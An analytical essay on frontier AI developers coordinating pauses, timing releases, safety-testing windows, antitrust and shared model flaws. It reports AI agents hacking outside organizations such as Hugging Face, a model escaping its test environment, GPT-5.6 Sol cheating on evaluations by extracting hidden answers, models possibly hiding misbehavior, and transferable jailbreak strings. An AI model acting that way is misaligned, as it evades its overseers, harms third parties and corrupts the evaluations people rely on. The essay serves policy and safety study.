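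Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the change but saw it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when competition makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped its promise partly because of competition.

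Whether the revision was reasonable depends on how rivals would have responded to restraint. If they would have raced anyway, Anthropic would have given up its place at the frontier for little benefit by holding back. In an assurance game, though, a firm promise from one developer could have given the others enough confidence to hold back, and withdrawing it made that less likely.

The condition about being ahead soon became relevant, because by September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. Amodei wrote that month that AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Anthropic could reply that this danger had not yet arrived, and its own leaders decide when the risk is significant enough.

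### The petition and the first pauses

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it.

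The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that this was why so many people could support it, since they only had to agree that slowing down might become necessary. He also quoted a count by Andrew Trask, which divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
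| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

About 96% of employees at these companies had not signed when Trask counted, though many may not have heard of the petition or may have disliked signing things publicly. SpaceXAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, so it was not purely an employee protest against management.

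John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help create "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. In an assurance game, Alder and Birch might both want to hold back but race because neither knows what the other wants. A public petition can help because each company learns the other's view and knows that the other has learned its own. It does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company would still gain by cheating.

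OpenAI had already stopped some training by then. Altman said the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, had forced it to pause. On August 18, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. These reports may describe the same pause, because the Associated Press later counted only one before September.

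These pauses are hard to explain as copying, since OpenAI was responding to its own failure. They also show that OpenAI could slow down alone despite competition. But pausing after a serious accident is partly ordinary self-protection, and OpenAI might not have paused if the same accident had happened to a rival.

### Why four leaders agreed on the same day

On September 12, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication. In an information cascade, at least some of them would have followed the others against their own judgment. There is little sign of this for Altman or Hassabis:

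- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, in a statement that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted on September 6.
- Altman had recently talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, the day before the essay.
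- A Google researcher who signed the July petition had named Hassabis as one of the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down.

Musk is more likely to have followed the others, since he had stayed out of previous industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But he had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked developers to pause their most advanced training for at least six months, so agreeing with Amodei was not a clear reversal. He also had a reason to agree whatever he thought of Amodei's judgment, because SpaceXAI was behind and could catch up if the leaders slowed down. In November, Musk was still promising that Grok 5 would soon overtake Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that his endorsement had not changed his plans much.

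A common shock explains the leaders' views better. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He wrote that every developer should act as if the breach had happened to it. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also pointed to Anthropic's report that users had sought its models' help with research that could contribute to biological weapons. Days before the essay, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

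But the breach had been public for more than seven weeks, so it cannot explain why four leaders spoke on the same Saturday. Coxon's warning explains only why they spoke that week. The obvious explanation for the day is the essay, which gave the others something specific to endorse.

Strategic complementarity helps explain why they were willing to do so. Martin thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. It was safer for Altman to agree once Amodei had spoken, and safer still because none of them had to slow down by any particular amount.

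The industry was also under strong political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, some legislators were begging the House speaker to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements would look like an election-season stunt or an attempt to shape regulation in their favor.

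On November 30, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind repeated their call for strict limits. If the election had been the only motive, the leaders should have lost interest after November 3. The repeated call therefore counts against Sacks' second suspicion but not his first, since the companies still expected regulation and wanted to influence it.

### What the developers did by December

The companies did more than talk, but nearly all of the actual slowing down was by OpenAI:

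| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI |
| September 22 | Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within hours of each other | Nobody |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
| October 15 and November 16 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, announced embedded evaluators | Nobody |
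| November and December | The two companies' chief scientists discussed common limits | Nobody yet |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography | Nobody |

Amodei's essay had left room for releases like those of September 22. He had written that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not stopping training or technical progress. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the promise hard to break.

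The September pause shows how hard it is for outsiders to see whether a company is slowing down. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing the incidents on September 25. But in November, OpenAI said the pause had started on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. If so, the pause lasted 11 days, and nobody outside the company knew about it for the first five. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna during those five days, so a rival that watched only its releases would have thought OpenAI was speeding up.

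The pause may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems, because chips not training a new model may be able to serve customers instead. Earlier that month, heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

The closest thing to a shared rule was a proposal by Pachocki in November. As Kaplan described it, developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

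A limit based only on pretraining loss would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, which helped make o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. A developer could therefore obey the limit and keep making its models more powerful. The proposal also leaves each developer to adopt the limits individually. That may reduce the legal risk, but the proposal has no provision for what happens if one of them refuses.

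On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published nearly identical statements about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they would move their own systems to safer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

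This is the clearest example of open coordination between the two companies, since they issued a joint text on the same day and said so. However, they coordinated on disclosing a danger, not on the pace of AI development. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder, because in this case neither company had to delay a model or give up customers, and both had an obvious interest in keeping attackers from learning the details first.

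### A plan for coordinated pausing

Researchers had worked out what a fuller agreement might look like three years earlier. Under the plan that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed, a pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose Alder discovers that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks:

1. Alder stops training and deploying the model, and does the same with similar models. It restricts access to any similar models that are already on sale.
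2. Birch and the other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models of their own. None of them publishes related research.
3. Alder contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with help from an outside auditor.
4. The developers resume work once they meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run such a system:

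| Version | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | The public and whistleblowers | Nobody can enforce them |
| A contract between developers | The developers, with financial penalties | Antitrust law, and a company can pay the penalty and carry on |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor | Developers may not trust it with so much power |
| A legal requirement | A regulator, with fines | Governments have to pass it, and laws are slow to change |

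They preferred the last two and thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what developers might accept. A shared auditor could also catch cheaters sooner, without requiring rivals to show each other their secrets.

Alaga and Schuett left open which test results should trigger a pause and which models count as similar. If Alder's model is dangerous because of an unusual training method, Birch has little reason to stop too. A developer that is behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up. And nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded.

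OpenAI followed part of this plan in July 2026, when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach and paused its own training, but its rivals had not committed to pause as well. METR now has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle become a shared auditor. But neither company has announced that METR may order a pause or warn the other company about a dangerous model.

### The antitrust problem

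US antitrust law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but not from independently making the same decision. OpenAI can therefore pause by itself, and Anthropic can pause the next day because it is worried about the same risk. A contract that requires both to pause is much riskier legally. Even a public offer to slow down if others do could break the law, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as violations.

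Alaga and Schuett thought that separate agreements with a third party might avoid the antitrust problem, though they noted that they were not antitrust experts. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. This may be too optimistic, because courts can treat an industry body's rules as an agreement among its members.

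Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a ruse" and argued for structuring safety talks differently until the government acts. Their suspicion is understandable, because a slowdown would protect the companies that are already ahead, and an exemption could let them discuss prices or customers while claiming to discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, which is consistent with Hanley and Rao's position, at least for measures a company can take alone.

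The law is less of an obstacle to sharing warnings. In 2014, US antitrust authorities said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies did it properly. The December statement on cryptography was closer to that kind of sharing than to an agreement to limit output, and the government had been involved from the start.

### The objection about China

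Sacks and others argued on the day of Amodei's essay that slowing down American developers could let Chinese ones catch up. Later that month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there.

Amodei accepted much of the objection. He wrote that American companies' lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and that a longer delay would create a serious security risk. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If American developers work at half speed, they will lose the lead after a year. They will have made six months' worth of progress in that time, which gives them six extra months for safety work, equal to the length of the lead. Stopping completely would also give them six months, but they would lose the lead in half the time.

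If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn partly from American research and products, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. But American developers may not want to use up their whole lead, and they would need to keep some in reserve in case they had misjudged its length.

A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. Amodei set out several levels of agreement, which Huamani and Chan summarized. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hardest of all. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But a training run inside a data center is much harder to see than missile silos, which governments could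 count from satellites.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe, Condon reported. The agreement could help in an assurance game, where each side needs to know what the other fears, but it is much weaker than an inspection system that could detect cheating within a few months.

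## What linked release decisions do to safety testing and shared risk

Developers that time their releases around one another could cut their tests short, overload the few outside organizations that test models, and release models with the same weakness at the same time. There is little evidence so far that a rival's launch shortens outside testing, although developers publish too little to rule it out. There is more evidence that models share weaknesses, but their similarity also makes one developer's accident a more useful warning to the others.

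### How long outsiders get to test a model

Most pre-deployment testing happens inside the company, and developers rarely say how long it takes. They more often disclose how long outside evaluators had a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects these times from evaluators' reports and developers' system cards (technical documents that accompany new models). Miclchen used Claude for the research and checked only some of the results.

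In the table, "UK institute" means the government's AI Security Institute, and "US center" means the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last column shows the number of days since another of the three big developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) had released a model, based mostly on Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Release | Disclosed outside testing | Days since a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
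| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting testers seven months earlier; time with the model not stated | Not counted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Not counted |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | About ten weeks, inferred from dates | Not counted |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | METR: 6 days, and 12 for the smaller o1-mini | Not counted |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | METR: about a week | 19 |
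| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | METR: 7 days | 3 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | METR: 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 16 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | METR: three weeks | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | UK institute: at most a week | 4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | METR: two weeks | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | UK institute: 8 days; US center: a week | 5 |
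| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days; US center: a week | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group: 8 days | 7 |

The EU's code of practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the table's models released after the code came out in July 2025, only GPT-5 could have met that standard. METR received the model four weeks before release but may not have kept access for the whole period.

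Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators use extra time to design tests for the particular model, fix bugs in them and run them again. Without that time, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

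Disclosure has become less precise since April 2026. Anthropic said that outsiders had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026). Two thousand hours could be one person working for a year or 50 people working for a week, so the figure cannot be compared with the others. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol but did not say for how long. In September, Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026).

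### Do rivals' launches shorten testing?

The table does not suggest that models released close to a rival's get shorter safety tests. Six of the nine models since January 2025 came out within a week of a rival's release. The longest disclosed test for each of those six averaged 11 days. For the other three, the average was ten days, or 12 if METR's figure for o3 is right rather than OpenAI's.

Test length seems to depend more on the developer than on release timing. None of Anthropic's models had a disclosed test longer than eight days, while three of OpenAI's five had tests of at least two weeks. The UK institute's shortest test, of Claude Opus 4.6, came after the longest gap between releases in the table. GPT-5 had one of the longest tests, even though Anthropic had released a model two days before it.

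In some cases, the order of events shows that a developer did not shorten a safety test in response to a rival's launch itself. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, so OpenAI could have shortened that test because of Opus 4.7 only if it had heard about the launch in advance.

Nine models are too few to settle the question, and total testing time may be the wrong measure. A race is most likely to shorten the final tests, which are run on the version customers will get. Outside testers had early versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks, but OpenAI's staff reportedly had only nine days for additional safety tests before the launch. Comparing planned testing with actual testing would be better, but developers do not publish their plans.

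Executives can also rush tests without a rival's launch to prompt them. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relayed a New York Times report that internal OpenAI emails showed executives calling for faster model testing months before the Hugging Face breach, while staff concerns about security went unheeded. Duball does not mention a competing release as the reason.

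Automation could make shorter testing periods less worrying, because ten thousand test runs that once took a month might take a day. METR has released Hawk, a platform for running very large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

Evaluators also have to interpret the test results. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and faster computers would not have settled how to count those attempts. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.

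METR also doubts that any test of a finished model, however long, can answer the most important questions. A model that shows less misbehavior than its predecessor may have improved, or it may have learned to hide the misbehavior. METR wrote that determining which happened requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### When several models arrive at once

Suppose five developers each give the same evaluator a model on the same day. The evaluator tests one model at a time and needs ten days for each. The models wait 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, an average of 20. If they had arrived two weeks apart, none would have waited, and the evaluator would have had four free days between tests.

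The evaluator has 50 days of work in both cases, so it has enough staff for a steady flow but not for a rush. A second team would cut the average wait from 20 days to eight, but both teams would often be idle.

Models wait in this way only if developers delay release until testing is finished. Outside testing is mostly voluntary, and the developer chooses the release date. If all five developers launched after ten days, the evaluator could give each model two days, or test one properly and skip the rest. A rush would therefore shorten or eliminate tests rather than delay releases.

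In July 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot, Google and Anthropic released models within 16 days. A single evaluator testing the five models one after another, for ten days each, would have had to start on June 4, five weeks before the first launch. No evaluator appears to have tried this. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only one evaluation that METR did with a developer that summer. It was of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had published it by June 26. METR attributed its uncertain results to the model's cheating rather than to a shortage of time or staff.

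That does not prove that evaluators could cope, because an evaluator might turn a developer away without announcing it. But outside testing had gaps long before the July rush. The blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access after that. Frontier releases were rare at the time, so crowding cannot explain the lack of access.

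The US government's testing center looks more vulnerable to a rush of releases. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the center had agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had a $10 million annual budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

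Testing many models at once could also cause problems for the developers. Charnock and colleagues note that a company needs staff to oversee outside evaluators, and that an evaluator working for several companies could accidentally carry technical knowledge from one to another. The risk of such a leak is probably greatest when the evaluator is testing two rivals' unreleased models in the same month.

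One way to avoid a rush is to stop tying tests to launches. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of single models. The pilot, with four developers, ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR lists six evaluations of particular models with developers in 2025 and two in 2026, so the drop in tests before launch may partly reflect this change of method.

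Periodic assessments let evaluators plan their workload, but a developer may release an important model between assessments. All the July releases fell between METR's first assessment and its second, which ran from August to October.

### The White House vetting plan

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful new models. They discussed a draft with developers on August 4 and finalized it that month. The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

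Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review therefore comes earlier than Forlini (2026) described in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which placed it just before general release.

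The length of the review determines what happens in a rush. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Suppose again that five models arrive together and each test takes ten days:

| Longest review | Models tested fully | Time for each model if reviewers divide it equally |
|---|---|---|
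| 14 days | 1 | 2.8 days |
| 30 days | 3 | 6 days |
| 90 days | 5 | 10 days |

A longer limit would therefore help most when developers release models together. If releases were two weeks apart, reviewers could test each model fully within the 14-day limit.

Whether such a review spreads releases out depends on how officials clear the models. If every model waits 30 days, the releases come a month later but stay as close together. If reviewers take models in turn, hold each until they have finished, and need ten days for each, five models that arrive together come out ten days apart. But if officials clear several models at one meeting, or lift a restriction on every developer at once, they create a cluster of releases.

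The government may have caused a small cluster of releases in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI began with a limited preview on June 26 at the government's request. Without that request, GPT-5.6's general release might not have fallen on July 9, the same day as Meta's release.

Developers also have a reason to skip a voluntary review. Suppose Alder submits its model and Birch does not. Birch can reach customers up to a month earlier, so Alder may skip the review next time. The secrecy makes this worse, because Alder cannot easily tell whether Birch's model fell below the threshold or Birch chose not to take part.

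The review also leaves out some rivals. It covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Officials told companies they were considering including open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). A review before release matters more for these models because a developer cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

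The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. That would add a step to each review but provide more testers during a rush.

### When two models share a flaw

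Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each have a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are unsafe is 1%, and the chance that at least one is unsafe is 19%. If the two models are always safe or unsafe together, each of these chances is 10%.

| Correlation | Both unsafe | Exactly one unsafe | At least one unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 14.5% |
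| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Correlation makes it less likely that at least one model fails but more likely that two fail together. Its effect on average damage depends on how much harm the second failure adds. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of being unsafe, and one unsafe model does $1 billion of damage. If two do $2 billion, the average is $200 million with or without correlation. If two do $5 billion, because hospitals and banks have no safe model to switch to, perfect correlation raises the average from $230 million to $500 million. But if either model alone would cause the same catastrophe and a second would add nothing, perfect correlation cuts the average from $190 million to $100 million.

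Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Some of this overlap may occur because certain wrong answers seem plausible, including to people.

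Attackers can also exploit similarities between models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for strings of odd-looking text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial models that the researchers could not look inside. The strings succeeded in 66% of attempts on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2, so a shared weakness may be more serious in some models than in others. Both models are old, and developers have since changed their safeguards.

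In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside organizations during testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). The three developers may have trained similar flaws into their models by rewarding high scores. They may also have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests, such as leaving a route to the internet. In either case, testing at one company would not have protected the others.

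Developers that release at the same time can't learn from a rival's failure before launching. If the correlation is 0.5 and Birch's model proves unsafe, the chance that Alder's is unsafe rises from 10% to 55%. But if they launched on the same day, both models are already in use when the flaw appears.

### A head start for defenders

An AI model that is good at finding security flaws helps both the people who repair software and those who attack it. Developers can favor the defenders by giving them the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice mathematically, in rounds that each last a week.

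Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. Attackers need only find the flaw and write code that exploits it, though they can also work backward from a published patch. Each step has a fixed chance of succeeding each week, and better AI raises that chance.

Landolt and colleagues estimated these chances by having GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts and judge several AI models from their test results. They estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an attack, compared with 22% and 14% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

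If both sides have Mythos Preview, attackers need about 7.1 weeks on average to prepare an attack, and defenders need about 10.2 weeks to send out a fix. If attackers have only Opus 4.6, they need 11.7 weeks, so the defenders usually finish first. In the full model, keeping attackers one generation behind reduced the frequency of attacks by almost a quarter, while giving better AI to both sides at once made attacks more frequent.

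For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to repair and 12 weeks with one. These lengths depend on an assumed cost of delay, because real figures are not public. Some head start was still best in at least 80% of repeated calculations with different chances of success.

Landolt and colleagues model only one AI developer and leave competition for later research, but their estimates allow a rough calculation of how a rival could shorten defenders' head start. Suppose Alder gives defenders a new AI model and plans to keep it from everyone else for 24 weeks. After eight weeks, Birch releases an equally capable model to the public. Attackers can now use Birch's model, so the defenders' head start ends 16 weeks early.

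| When attackers get an equally capable model | Average time to prepare an attack |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 7.1 weeks |
| After 8 weeks | 9.6 weeks |
| After 24 weeks | 11.5 weeks |

Defenders still need 10.2 weeks, so Birch's launch puts the attackers slightly ahead again on average, not counting attacks based on published repairs. The launch also removes Alder's reason to wait, because further delay costs Alder money and no longer keeps the ability from attackers. Alder may then release its model at once, and the two launches would look like copying or a race for customers.

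Real head starts have been shorter than 24 weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9, so the defenders had a head start of at most ten weeks. It did not end completely then, because Fable 5 included filters to block dangerous cyber requests.

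There is no evidence that a rival forced Anthropic to end this period early. The company had said it would release such a model once its safeguards were strong enough. OpenAI gave its partners only 13 days with a preview of GPT-5.6 before general release. A rival, as well as the government, may have influenced that timing, but neither company has said so.

### When acting together lowers the risk

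If Alder and Birch both withheld their models from the public for 24 weeks, defenders would get the whole head start and neither company would lose customers to the other. A shared minimum testing time, such as the 20 business days in the EU's code, would help similarly. The benefit would last only until a developer outside the arrangement released an equally capable model.

Joint delay doesn't help defenders if nobody outside the companies can use the models. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, withholding a new AI system from everyone leaves defenders and attackers no better or worse off. Siegler compared August 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, to a car race under a caution flag. He added that the companies might have had other reasons, such as controlling spending or a shortage of computing power. Whatever the reason, the delay would have helped defenders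 only if they could use the models in the meantime.

Sharing warnings has fewer drawbacks, since it doesn't require anyone to postpone a launch, and the warnings are more useful the more similar the models are. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for them, although neither company has described the order of events in detail.

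Taylor, who set up the US government's testing center and now heads an AI company, wants public, standardized testing tools. Common tools would save evaluators from building new tests during every rush and make results easier to compare. They could also cause every developer to miss the same dangers. Suppose each test misses a tenth of unsafe models. If Alder and Birch use different tests whose misses are unrelated, the chance that two unsafe models both pass is 1%. If they use the same test and their models share a flaw it can't detect, both pass. A common test therefore works best as a minimum, with at least one evaluator looking for dangers it doesn't cover.
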